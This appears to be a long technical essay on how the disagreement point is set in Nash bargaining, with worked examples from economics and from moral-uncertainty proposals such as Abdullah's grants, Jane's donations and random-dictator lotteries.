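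A breakdown in bargaining may not be final. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggested that after each escalation the parties may bargain again from a less comfortable position, so a conflict has a series of fallbacks.

### When the parties can walk away

If the parties can leave, there is a good case for using their fallbacks as the zeros. Nobody will sign an agreement that is worse for them than leaving, and what would happen if someone left is a factual question that doesn't require judging what anybody deserves. But the facts don't always support using a party's best alternative as its zero.

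Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish deadlock from breakdown. In a deadlock, the parties bargain forever. In a breakdown, one of them leaves for good and both take their best outside option. If each party makes a single final demand, incompatible demands end the talks, so the breakdown point is the right zero. If the parties can keep making offers, a threat to leave is credible only when leaving would be better for that party than the deal on offer. The right zero is then the deadlock point, and the outside options only rule out agreements that are worse for one party than leaving.

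Suppose Ann and Ben can argue for as long as they like while the bakery runs as it does now. The deadlock point is 50 for Ann and 40 for Ben, so Ann gets 65. The hotel job she could take instead pays 60, less than the 65 she already gets, so it doesn't affect the deal. If the hotel raises its offer to 70, she gets exactly 70, because Ben has to match the offer but has no reason to exceed it. Using the outside options as the zeros would instead give her 75 before the raise and 80 after it.

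Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for often using outside options as disagreement payoffs. They tested the alternative prediction that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it. This prediction performed well against the usual method.

The zero also depends on why the parties want to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In the first, they settle because they are impatient, and in the second, because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to the Nash solution if we choose the right disagreement point. That point is continued deadlock in the first model and whatever would follow a collapse in the second.

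When the same parties bargain repeatedly, each agreement can become the zero for the next negotiation. Binmore and Eguia point out that when legislators fail to agree on a budget, the previous year's budget often stays in force. A legislator who wants more next year therefore has an added reason to fight for a larger allocation this year.

### Three or more parties

*unpacking geometric rationality*, the December 2025 post, uses each party's best alternative to an agreement as that party's zero. The post explains that this becomes unclear with more than two parties. Two parties can only work together or not, but among three, two may want to work together while the third does not. As a simplification, the post assumes that each party goes its own way unless everyone agrees.

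This assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose that Carl, Dina and Eve can earn 120 by working together, that any two of them can earn 90, and that nobody can earn anything alone. If failure means that all three work alone, their zeros are all 0 and they get 40 each. If it means that Carl and Dina carry on without Eve and share their earnings equally, the zeros are 45, 45 and 0, and the three get 55, 55 and 10. But Eve could try to team up with Carl or Dina instead, and nothing in the example makes one pair more likely than another. We can't set everyone's zero at 45, the half-share each would get in a pair, because the zeros would then add up to 135, which is more than the 120 they can earn together.

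Binmore and Eguia reach a similar conclusion about another case with three players. We can use the theory to work out what each pair would agree on, but which pair forms depends on historical or accidental factors. Sákovics helped to develop a more systematic approach for groups of any size, in which a function assigns a disagreement point to each set of feasible outcomes. The idea is that the agreement depends on how the parties would resolve the conflict that follows a disagreement. This fills the gap in the theory, but it makes the zero depend on who would win that conflict.

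Grouping people can change which plan wins, even when all the members of each group agree. Suppose two teams each score a plan by the product of their members' gains. One plan scores 6 for each team, and another scores 4 for one team and 10 for the other. If we multiply everyone's gains together, the unequal plan wins by 40 to 36. But if each team first subtracts the 3 it would score without the other, the equal plan wins by 9 to 7. *unpacking geometric rationality* traces the reversal to the teams' fallback scores, which add terms that don't appear when all the members bargain as individuals.

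### Owen's rich and poor bargainers

Even a clear and undisputed status quo can lead to an unattractive division. Nakamura and Kaneko report an example by Guillermo Owen in which two people will receive $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. One is very rich and the other owns $100. Each person's utility is the logarithm of the money they own, and the zero is the utility of what they own now.

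Let the rich person receive x dollars. A logarithm is almost a straight line over a range that is tiny compared with the person's wealth, so the rich person's gain is proportional to x, and we can choose the unit so that it equals x. The other person goes from $100 to $(200 − x), a gain of ln(2 − x/100). The Nash solution therefore maximises

x × ln(2 − x/100)

which is highest when

ln(2 − x/100) = x/(200 − x)

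Both sides are about 0.375 when x is 54.5, so the rich person gets about $54.50 and the other about $45.50. Nakamura and Kaneko give the rich person's share as $54.40, which is the result for someone who owns about $5,000.

The solution gives the rich person more than half of the $100 because the poorer person values the first dollars most. Starting from $50 each, moving a dollar to the rich person raises that person's gain by 2 per cent and lowers the other's by only about 1.6 per cent. The rich person's share grows as the other person gets poorer, and would be about $77 if the poorer person owned just $1. A utilitarian who used the same logarithm for both would give the whole $100 to the poorer person.

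The obvious objection is that the rule favours people in a strong position. One reply is that Nash's theory is a prediction of the bargain two rational people would strike, not a judgement of whether it is fair. The poorer person has more to fear from a failure to agree, and a rich one can exploit that. This is a good defence of the theory as a prediction, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the Nash product to decide what would be fair, or what to do when torn between moral theories.

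### Why moral theories have no fallback

If bargaining fails, Ann can take the hotel job, but a moral theory has no such fallback. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call bargaining between theories "only metaphorical" and see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They therefore treat the disagreement point as a choice, and look for one that makes the whole approach give satisfactory advice. They suggest setting the zero at doing nothing, among other options. Another option is to set it at whatever would be best on non-moral grounds, in which case an agent's non-moral preferences, such as its taste in holidays, could affect how it resolves a conflict between two moral theories.

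What counts as doing nothing is clear in some decisions, but it can depend on arrangements that have no moral importance. Suppose that Abdullah's grant money will go unspent unless he awards it, and that this outcome has a value of 0 under both theories. Then d = (0, 0), and he chooses the disease eradication project a3, whose product is 135, compared with 100 for the cash transfers a1.

Suppose the grants office renews last year's award unless Abdullah intervenes, and that last year he funded a1. Doing nothing then funds cash transfers again, so d = (10, 10). Only a1 is admissible, because every other application scores below 10 on theory 2. He has to reject a3 even though it is 5 units better on theory 1 and only 1 unit worse on theory 2. If the rat experiments were up for renewal instead, d would be (−50, 0), and a1 would beat a3 by 600 to 585. All these cases have the same applications,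 theories and credences, and differ only in an office procedure.

An available default that lies on the Pareto frontier always wins in this way, because any departure from it leaves some party below its zero. That makes sense for Ann and Ben, since whoever stood to lose could refuse to sign. But Abdullah needs nobody's signature, so he would need another reason to let the default protect one of his theories from every loss.

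### Giving each theory a share of the agent's resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, supply a fallback by giving each theory resources of its own. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She should fund deworming pills for distant children according to one moral theory, and local soup kitchens according to another. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

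In their Moral Marketplace Theory, Jane imagines a representative for each theory and gives each one a share of her money equal to her credence in that theory. The zero is the outcome in which every representative spends its share as its theory recommends. Representatives may sign contracts with one another, but only if both sides benefit. In an earlier essay, *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) compared this to two friends who want to eat at different restaurants and go their separate ways if they can't find a compromise.

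Jane's representatives have nothing to trade, so the default applies and she splits her donations. The default also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Peter Singer holds that people in rich countries should give away much of their wealth. On Plant's account, someone with 10 per cent credence in that view gives away roughly 10 per cent of their wealth.

Contracts matter when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose that Jane is instead torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can give fractions f, c and m of her money to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the two theories the values

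10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

With equal credences, the default is to give half to fertility treatment and half to contraception. The two donations cancel out, so the result is worth 0 on both theories. The Nash solution is to give everything to malaria nets, which is worth 3 on each theory, for a product of 9.

Unlike Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, so Jane's credences affect the result only through the zero. If she has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the default is worth 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. Maximising the product then sends about 12 per cent of her money to fertility treatment and the rest to malaria nets. At 90 per cent credence, fertility treatment gets 78 per cent. Plant suggested that when one theory controls nearly all the money, the representatives may find no compromise and act separately. That is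 true if the only possible contract puts everything into malaria nets. But both theories gain whenever each representative moves the same sum to malaria nets, however unequal their shares.

Some decisions involve nothing that an agent can divide. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding for the agent equal to the agent's credence in the theory. In their main example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The agent has equal credence in a theory on which all these animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe:

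| | All count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Default: a coin toss between the two shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither is better than the toss on both theories and is also the Nash solution. Kaczmarek and colleagues value it at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of animals saved, but the result is the same.

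When no contract is possible, the recommendation can be the lottery itself. Suppose an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells it to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids this. The default is a 10 per cent chance of pushing him, and no contract is better for both theories. In one version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' account, the agent follows the lottery, and in the other it takes the likeliest option and leaves the man alone. They disagree about randomising here, which one of them finds plausible and another "wildly unattractive".

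If doing nothing were the zero, the agent would leave the man alone whatever its credences were. Even if it had 99 per cent credence that it should push him, any chance of pushing him would put the other theory below its zero. The lottery-ticket default avoids this, because a theory with little credence starts with little control.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the analogy with people who own and trade property gives their zero a motivation that a freely chosen disagreement point lacks. Their zero is also more definite than "doing nothing", since Jane knows how much money she has and how confident she is in each theory. But credence in a theory is not ownership of anything, and someone who doubts that Jane should divide her money in proportion to her credences will also doubt that her theories start out with proportional shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that they built in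 proportionality as the default response, so their theory's recommendation of proportional giving is not independent evidence for it.

Owen's numbers show how this differs from a zero of no donations. Suppose an agent with equal credence in two theories has $100 to give away. On the first theory, every dollar given to its favoured cause does the same amount of good. On the second, the favoured cause has already received $100, and the good done grows with the logarithm of the total it receives. Neither theory values the other's cause. If the zero is giving nothing, the first cause gets about $54.50 and the second about $45.50, the same split as between the rich and poor bargainers. If each theory instead starts with $50 of its own, neither can gain without a loss to the other, so each cause gets $50.

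## The worst outcome as the zero

In Owen's example, setting the zero at what each person owns now favours the rich bargainer, and a much lower zero removes this advantage. Nakamura and Kaneko place their origin at a state that is among the worst for every member of society, such as one in which everyone dies. They state explicitly that the origin is not the status quo.

Suppose both people value money by its logarithm, owning one dollar is as bad as dying, and the rich person owns a million dollars. Even when the poorer person has $200, another dollar raises their gain by about 0.09 per cent, while it would raise the rich person's gain by less than 0.00001 per cent. The Nash product is therefore highest when the whole $100 goes to the poorer person, as Nakamura and Kaneko also find.

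### Four conditions and a product

Nakamura and Kaneko look for a rule that turns everyone's preferences between lotteries into a single ranking for society. They impose four conditions:

- Pareto: if everybody prefers one lottery to another, society ranks it higher.
- Independence with neutrality: society's ranking of two lotteries depends only on how each person ranks those two, the origin and mixtures of the three. What the alternatives are called makes no difference.
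- Anonymity: if two people exchange preferences, society's ranking stays the same.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the lotteries never reverses a strict ranking.

They prove that only one rule meets all four, which is to rank lotteries by the product of everyone's expected gains over the origin.

The independence condition refers to the origin as well as to the two lotteries, p and q. If it referred only to p and q, a slight preference would count for as much as an overwhelming one, because a person's preferences among mixtures of p and q show only which of the two the person prefers. With the origin as a third point, each person's preferences also determine the ratio of p's gain to q's, and society may take that ratio into account.

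Each person's zero is now fixed but their unit is still free, which is enough to produce a product. With two people, we can write their gains as a pair. If we multiply one person's gains by a positive number, they still represent the same preferences, so society's ranking can't change. By anonymity, (4, 1) and (1, 4) are equally good.

If (4, 1) were better than (2, 2), the ranking would still hold after halving all the first person's gains and doubling all the second's, so (2, 2) would be better than (1, 4). Then (4, 1) would be better than (1, 4), which contradicts anonymity. Assuming that (2, 2) is better contradicts anonymity in the same way. So the two pairs are equally good, and both have a product of 4.

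The same argument matches any pair of positive gains with an equal pair with the same product, and the Pareto condition then ranks the equal pairs. A longer version covers any number of people. Continuity is needed only for options that leave somebody at the origin, all of which tie for last place. Kaneko (1984), in *Reformulation of the Nash social welfare function for a continuum of individuals*, showed that the continuity condition is unnecessary for a society with a continuum of members.

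The proof requires the origin only to be fixed and low enough that nobody falls below it. The theorem is therefore a good argument for multiplying gains once we have an origin, but it gives no reason to prefer one sufficiently low origin to another.

Ng (1981), in *On the Acceptable Form of Social Welfare Functions*, objects that near the origin a barely perceptible change for one person can outweigh enormous changes for others. Raising someone's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, so the rule would justify taking 6 per cent of their gains from each of ten other people, even if those gains were in the hundreds. A defender can reply that someone so close to the worst possible state has a very strong claim to help, but the help may leave them almost as badly off as before.

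### One dose and two patients

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi objects to the principle that we should do the best we can for whoever is worst off. Nakamura and Kaneko adapt his objection to test their own rule on a medical case. Two patients need a medicine, but there is only one dose. The dose would give patient 2 a 1/2 probability of recovery in one version of the case and only 1/100 in another. Suppose that the dose would certainly cure patient 1, that either patient would die without it, and that each cares only about their own survival.

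If patient 1 gets the dose with probability q, and patient 2 would recover with probability r, their chances of survival are q and (1 − q)r. The product is

r × q(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1/2 whatever r is. The rule therefore advises a fair coin in both versions. With r at 1/100, the coin saves about half a life on average, while simply treating patient 1 saves one. Harsanyi's target does worse still, since equalising the two chances of survival means giving patient 2 the dose 99 per cent of the time.

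This happens because the product's ranking of options doesn't depend on the unit used for each patient's gains, which is also what made the product attractive. Cutting patient 2's chance of recovery from 1/2 to 1/100 divides all of patient 2's gains by 50. That has the same effect on the product as a change of unit, so the ranking stays the same.

Nakamura and Kaneko reply that the patients may also care about each other. If patient 2's chance is 1/100, patient 2 only has to value patient 1's survival at 0.5% of their own for the rule to give patient 1 the dose for certain. If the chance is 1/2, patient 2 has to value it at 25% of their own.

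This makes the coin toss less likely in practice, but oddly, it means that patient 2 loses the dose by being considerate and would keep an even chance of it by being selfish. Being considerate doesn't help patient 1 either. If patient 1 valued both lives equally and patient 2 were selfish, patient 1's chance of getting the dose would fall slightly, to 49.5 per cent. The objection still applies to two strangers who are indifferent to each other, which is the case a doctor would want the rule to settle.

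The fair coin also depends on death being exactly at the zero. Suppose there is something slightly worse than death, such as dying after a long illness, and we count both patients' gains from there. Let the distance from this outcome to death be c, on a scale where survival is 1 better than death. The best chance of treating patient 1 becomes

q = 1/2 + c(1 − r)/(2r)

up to a maximum of 1. With r at 1/100, patient 1 gets the dose for certain once c reaches 1/99. So a zero about one per cent lower turns a coin toss into the advice most people would have given in the first place. With r at 1/2, the zero has to be as far below death as death is below survival.

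### When people disagree about the worst

There may be no state that is among the worst for everybody and so could serve as the origin. Someone who would rather die than live under a certain regime has a different worst outcome from someone who would enjoy running it. Sprumont (2018) makes this criticism in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* and sets each person's zero at their own worst outcome. The disagreement point is then a list of everyone's lowest utility levels, which need not all occur in the same state of the world.

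Sprumont derives the product from three conditions, two of which are versions of Pareto and continuity. The third requires that adding an outcome to the list of relevant possibilities not change how society ranks the existing options, provided nobody finds the new outcome worse than what they already considered worst.

Using the worst outcome as the zero is attractive because the worst outcome is often easier to identify than the best. In Sprumont's example, one person has disease A and another has disease B, and researchers may find no treatment, a good treatment or an excellent one for each. No treatment is clearly the worst result, but nobody may know whether an excellent treatment for B is even possible. Rules that set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then add the scores, count a good treatment for B as 1/2 if an excellent one is possible and as 1 if not, so their ranking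 of policies can depend on whether it is possible. The rules in *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025), which take the lowest of several weighted sums of such scores, also require knowing the best outcome. The product doesn't, because doubling one person's scores doesn't change its ranking.

We could instead set the zero at each person's best outcome and minimize the product of their losses. Sprumont shows that this rule works against compromise. If two people want opposite things, giving one of them everything produces losses of 0 and 1, with a product of 0, while a coin toss produces an expected loss of 1/2 for each, with a product of 1/4. The rule therefore selects giving one person everything over the coin toss.

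New outcomes that somebody finds worse than all the others can still reverse the product's ranking. Let person 1 prefer x to y and person 2 prefer y to x. With no other outcomes in play, the product ranks a coin toss between them above either one. Now add a third outcome, z, which is much worse than both for person 1 and much better than both for person 2:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
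| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss between x and y | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule now ranks the certainty of y above the toss, although neither involves z. This is worse for person 1, and it happens because the difference between x and y is small compared with their distance from z. Sprumont also proves that every rule satisfying the Pareto and continuity conditions is vulnerable to some addition of this kind, so abandoning the product wouldn't fully solve the problem.

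### The worst conceivable outcome

How much this matters depends on which outcomes we count. Counting every conceivable outcome would stop the zero from moving whenever a new possibility comes up, but there may be no worst conceivable outcome. For a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing, any universe full of suffering would be worse with one more sufferer in it, so utility has no lower bound and there is nowhere to put the zero.

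Sprumont assumes that each person's utility is bounded, and sets the zero at the highest level that no outcome falls below. There may be no outcome at that level. Suppose each further year of some torment is half as bad as the year before, so that utility falls to −1, −1.5, −1.75 and so on, approaching −2 without reaching it. The zero is then −2. A small advantage is that no outcome triggers the veto, because none reaches the zero.

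If there is a worst possible outcome, it will usually be far worse than anything at stake in an ordinary decision. The product then behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the depths of the zeros determine how the theories' values trade off against each other. Abdullah, for example, has equal credence in his two theories. If the worst conceivable catastrophe is worth −100,000 on each, he funds the disease eradication project, a3. If it is worth −1,000,000 on theory 1, which also counts the animals that would suffer, and still −100,000 on theory 2, he funds the cash transfers, a1, the best option on theory 2.

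So theory 1 does worse in a dispute over four modest grants because it counts more victims in a disaster that none of the grants would cause or prevent. Abdullah would also have to know roughly how bad each theory's catastrophe is, measured in units as small as the differences between the applications. Guesses about this vary by far more than a factor of ten.

### The worst available option

A more modest policy is to set the zero using only the options available to the agent. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves define the anti-utopia point of a set of options as the list of each theory's lowest utility among those options. These lowest utilities may come from different options, so there may be no option or lottery that puts every theory at its zero at once. This zero exists whenever the options' utilities are bounded below, and it keeps catastrophes outside the agent's options from affecting the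 calculation.

In Abdullah's case, theory 1 assigns its lowest value, −50, to the migraine research on rats, a4, and theory 2's lowest value is 0. With (−50, 0) as the zero point, he chooses a1. If nobody had submitted a4, the lowest values would be 10 and 0, and he would choose the disease eradication project, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Both a1 and the vegan leaflets, a2, would score zero.

Abdullah would never fund a4, but including it changes which of the other applications he funds. The result also depends on exactly how bad a4 is for animals. If a4 scored −20 on theory 1, a3 would still win, and if it scored −35, a1 and a3 would tie. An applicant who wanted the cash transfers to win could therefore submit a second proposal, deliberately designed to be terrible for animals and certain to be rejected.

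Cotton-Barratt and Greaves use the example to motivate a principle they call independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. An option is Pareto-dominated if another available option is better on at least one theory and no worse on any. The principle applies to pairs of decisions that have the same theories, credences and Pareto frontier, and differ only in their dominated options. An option that solves one decision must also solve the other if it is available there.

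This condition is weaker than Nash's, under which removing any unchosen option leaves the solution unchanged. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes Nash's condition as a long-standing target of criticism. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves mention one reason to doubt it, that the best result a party could hope for may reasonably affect what it will settle for. It is harder to see why an option that nobody has reason to choose should affect the solution.

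The Nash solution satisfies both conditions when the disagreement point is fixed, but it can violate them when we calculate that point from the options. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves therefore suggest taking the lowest values from the Pareto frontier only. This excludes the rat experiments, so the zeros are 10 and 0, and Abdullah chooses a3 whether or not anyone submits a4.

If the zero is set from the frontier, he funds a3 when his credence in theory 1 is between 10 and 50 per cent. If it is set at the worst of all four applications, he stays with a1 until that credence passes 54.5 per cent. Including a4 therefore works against theory 1, the theory that objects to it.

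The repair works for options that are strictly off the frontier, but the boundary is sharp:

| Applications | Zeros from all options | Choice | Zeros from the frontier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (−50, 0) | a1 | (10, 0) | a3 |
| Without a4 | (10, 0) | a3 | (10, 0) | a3 |
| All four, with a4 worth 10.01 on theory 2 | (−50, 0) | a1 | (−50, 0) | a1 |
| Without a2 and a4 | (10, 9) | Even lottery between a1 and a3 | (10, 9) | Even lottery between a1 and a3 |

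In the third row, the rat experiments are very slightly better for humans than the cash transfers. No application now dominates a4, so it joins the frontier with its score of −50. Abdullah still wouldn't fund it, because it is 60 units worse than a1 on theory 1 and only a hundredth of a unit better on theory 2. A change of that size in the estimated benefit of an unfunded project switches the grant from a3 to a1.

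In the last row, removing an unchosen option on the frontier changes the decision. If the vegan leafleters withdraw, theory 2's lowest value on the frontier rises from 0 to 9, and Abdullah goes from choosing a3 outright to tossing a coin. Someone who rejects Nash's stronger condition may accept this, since a2 was at least one theory's first choice. The third row is more troubling because it involves an option that is only barely undominated.

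With two theories, setting each theory's zero at its worst point on the frontier also means that neither theory's favourite option can be chosen for certain. The best point on the frontier for one theory is the worst for the other, so the Nash product there is zero. If Abdullah has 99 per cent credence in the humans-only theory, he still has to give a3 a 10 per cent chance and a1 only 90 per cent. This keeps unlikely theories from being ignored, but it applies even when the decision is very important according to the likelier theory and trivial according to the other.

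### Saving the world and playing video games

The worst available outcome seems a more natural zero when the parties are dividing a resource and each party's worst outcome is to get none of it. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who is two thirds committed to saving the world and one third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and has to decide in advance how to spend their time in each. An hour spent trying to save the world accomplishes twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on.

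Let pᵢ be the share of time spent saving the world in world i. The world-saving part's utility is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, and the gaming part's utility is the time left over, 5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅. Each utility is zero when its part gets no time. With weights of 2/3 for the world-saving part and 1/3 for the gaming part, the Nash solution is to spend all the time on games in worlds 1 and 2 and all the time on saving the world in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

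Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the desire to play. Someone who wants to play games wants to play in the world they are actually in, and is not satisfied by the thought that they would be playing in another one. So he splits the gaming part into five, one for each world, each with weight 1/15 and utility 1 − pᵢ. The solution becomes pᵢ = (i − 1)/i. Even in world 5, where effort achieves most, the person now keeps a fifth of their time for games.

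Suppose instead that the gaming side counts only what it gets beyond a quarter of the time. With one gaming part, its zero rises from 0 to 1.25. With five, each zero rises from 0 to 1/4. The shares of time for saving the world are then:

| World | One gaming part, zero at no games | One gaming part, higher zero | Five gaming parts, zero at no games | Five gaming parts, higher zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
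| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

With a single gaming part, only world 3 changes, because the person there was on the borderline between working and playing. With five parts, the time for saving the world in world i becomes pᵢ = (1 − z)(i − 1)/i, where z is the new zero, so raising the zero to a quarter cuts that time by a quarter in every world.

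A small practical fact could cause this change. Suppose the person discovers they can't work more than three quarters of the time in any world without falling ill. The least gaming time available is now a quarter, so a rule that counts from the worst available outcome must use the higher zeros. Counting from the frontier doesn't prevent this, because the plans ruled out were on the frontier.

The original five-part plan exceeds the limit on working time only in world 5, where it called for 80 per cent. If the zeros stayed at no games and the person respected the limit, work in world 5 would drop to 75 per cent and work in the other worlds would change by at most two percentage points. Moving the zeros as well cuts work in world 2 from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent, although the original plan for world 2 carried no risk of making anyone ill.

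## A random choice as the zero

A zero set at the worst outcome depends only on the extremes of what is possible. The zero can instead be set at what each party could expect from a random decision. This idea has two versions, which differ in what is chosen at random.

The random dictator point is based on a lottery that selects one party, with probability equal to its weight, to pick its favourite option. Each party's zero is its expected utility from this lottery. In Abdullah's case, theory 1 would pick the vegan leaflets, a2, and theory 2 would pick the cash transfers, a1. If he has equal credence in the two theories, theory 1's zero is halfway between 20 and 10, and theory 2's is halfway between 0 and 10, so d = (15, 5).

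The uniform point comes from picking an option at random, with each option on the list equally likely. Averaging over the four applications gives d = (−1.25, 4.75).

The random dictator point treats every unit of credence equally, while the uniform point treats every option equally. Changing Abdullah's credences therefore moves only the random dictator point. Including the rat experiments, a4, affects only the uniform point, because they are nobody's favourite.

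The two zeros lead to different grants. On the Pareto frontier, only the disease eradication project, a3, and lotteries between a3 and a2 leave both theories at or above (15, 5). A lottery that selects a2 with probability t brings gains of 5t and 4 − 9t. Their product is highest when t is 2/9, so Abdullah gives a3 a 7/9 chance and a2 a 2/9 chance. From the uniform point he funds a3 with certainty, because theory 1's zero of −1.25 lies between −6.25 and about 12.6, the range in which a3 is chosen without a lottery.

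### The case for drawing a dictator

Abdullah could actually let a randomly selected theory decide, so at least one lottery always leaves every theory at or above its zero. He needs to know only his credences and how each theory values the options, not what would happen if he did nothing or how bad the worst catastrophe is. If a theory has a single favourite option, that option always lies on the frontier, so adding dominated options doesn't move the zero.

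The zero also stays the same if the agent splits a theory into several versions that agree about the options. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use such splitting to argue against the rule of following the theory one finds most likely. Suppose an agent has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism. Egoism is then the most likely single theory, so the agent following this rule acts on it. If the agent draws a dictator instead, the utilitarian option still has a 90 per cent chance of being chosen. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves note that splitting doesn't affect the weighted Nash product either, since x^α × x^β = x^(α+β).

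That second result holds only if the weights are exponents. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, and their recommendations do change when a theory splits. If Jane lists total utilitarianism as two identical theories with 30 per cent credence each, instead of one with 60 per cent, the share of her money going to fertility treatment rises from about 12 per cent to about 21 per cent.

Putting the weights in the exponents counts them twice, once in the zero and once in the product. Suppose the frontier is the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1 and party 1 has a weight of 0.9, so that the random dictator point is (0.9, 0.1). With equal exponents the solution is about (0.96, 0.29). With the weights as exponents it is about (0.99, 0.16), which gives party 2 little more than half of what it gets with equal exponents. An agent who uses this zero has to accept either the sensitivity to splitting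 or the double counting.

Newberry and Ord also give a reason to think of the draw as a fallback. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the most popular option always won, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else. Under the lottery, even a small minority's preferred option might win, so all the delegates have a reason to look for a compromise.

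Newberry and Ord then suggest that the agent should take the option with the most votes, while the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real. They dislike the name "random dictator" for their voting system because delegates may end up voting for a compromise. But if the delegates make no deals, the lottery gives the random dictator point, as do the lottery tickets that Kaczmarek and colleagues hand out for indivisible choices.

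When money is being divided, however, a random fallback can change the split. In the earlier case of $100 and two causes, one of them with diminishing returns, each cause got $50 when each theory owned half. If the fallback is a coin toss for the whole $100, the cause without diminishing returns gets about $54.30. For the theory whose cause has diminishing returns, $50 for certain is worth more than an even chance of $100, so the toss gives that theory a lower zero than owning half did.

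### When there are only two options

With two parties that favour different options, and no third option, the random dictator point leads to the same lottery as a zero at each party's lower utility. On the earlier scales, with each party's favourite at 1 and the other option at 0, party 1 receives

u₁ = d₁ + w₁(1 − d₁ − d₂)

With both zeros at 0, this is w₁, so party 1 gets its favourite with a probability equal to its weight. This is Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's Proposition 1, that the Nash solution is the random dictator lottery when we count from the lowest utilities. If we count from the random dictator point, the zeros are w₁ and w₂. These add up to 1, so there is nothing left to share, and any departure from those probabilities would put one party below its zero.

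The result also covers an agent who can split a budget between two charities, where each theory values only the money given to its own charity, in proportion to the amount. If the agent has 70 per cent credence in the first theory, they may split the money 70 to 30 or use a 70–30 lottery to choose one charity to receive all of it, because the Nash product depends only on expected values. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, and they count this against the Nash approach.

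The uniform point does worse in this case. With two options it is (1/2, 1/2), which also lies on the frontier, so the agent must toss a fair coin even if she is 99 per cent confident in theory 1. If theory 2's favourite were listed three times, the chance of choosing theory 1's favourite would fall to a quarter.

### Ties and extreme favourites

The random dictator point isn't always well defined. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her credence between four moral views. A view with 40 per cent of her credence favours pork pie, one with 30 per cent favours linguine with clams, and one with 10 per cent favours lentil curry. The last 20 per cent goes to a view that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes. If this view were chosen, it wouldn't determine which of the two to order, so the chance of curry could be anything from 10 to 30 per cent, which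 matters on the view concerned with clams.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves mention the problem in a footnote and set it aside. Ties are harmless if every other theory is indifferent between the tied options too, but otherwise they can decide the outcome. Suppose the rat experiments were worth 10 to humans instead of 0, so that a1 and a4 tied for first place on theory 2:

| Theory 2's choice if it comes up | Zeros | Abdullah's choice |
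|---|---|---|
| a1 | (15, 5) | a3 with chance 7/9, otherwise a2 |
| A coin toss between a1 and a4 | (0, 5) | a3 |
| a4 | (−15, 5) | a1 |

A natural repair is to use the other theory to break the tie, which gives the first row. But if the experiments are worth 10.01 to humans, there is no tie, and a4 is then the best option under theory 2. Theory 1's zero drops by 30 units, and Abdullah funds a1.

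A party's zero depends on how much it would suffer from the others' favourites. Theory 1 has a weaker position here because theory 2 marginally prefers something dreadful, which Abdullah would never fund. Among people, this would reward anyone who could convincingly claim to want an outcome that the others hate. Moral theories can't bluff, but an agent may still wonder why a theory with a cruel ideal should have a stronger position in a dispute about something else.

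### An equal chance of every house

The uniform point is used in the economics of random assignment, which studies how to match people one-to-one with houses, school places or other goods without money. The solution is a lottery over matchings. Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, use the Nash solution as a benchmark for what each person deserves. They argue that the disagreement point has to be a matching, because leaving someone without a house isn't an option. Since everyone has the same claim, they use a uniformly random matching. Each person's zero is then the average of their values for all the houses.

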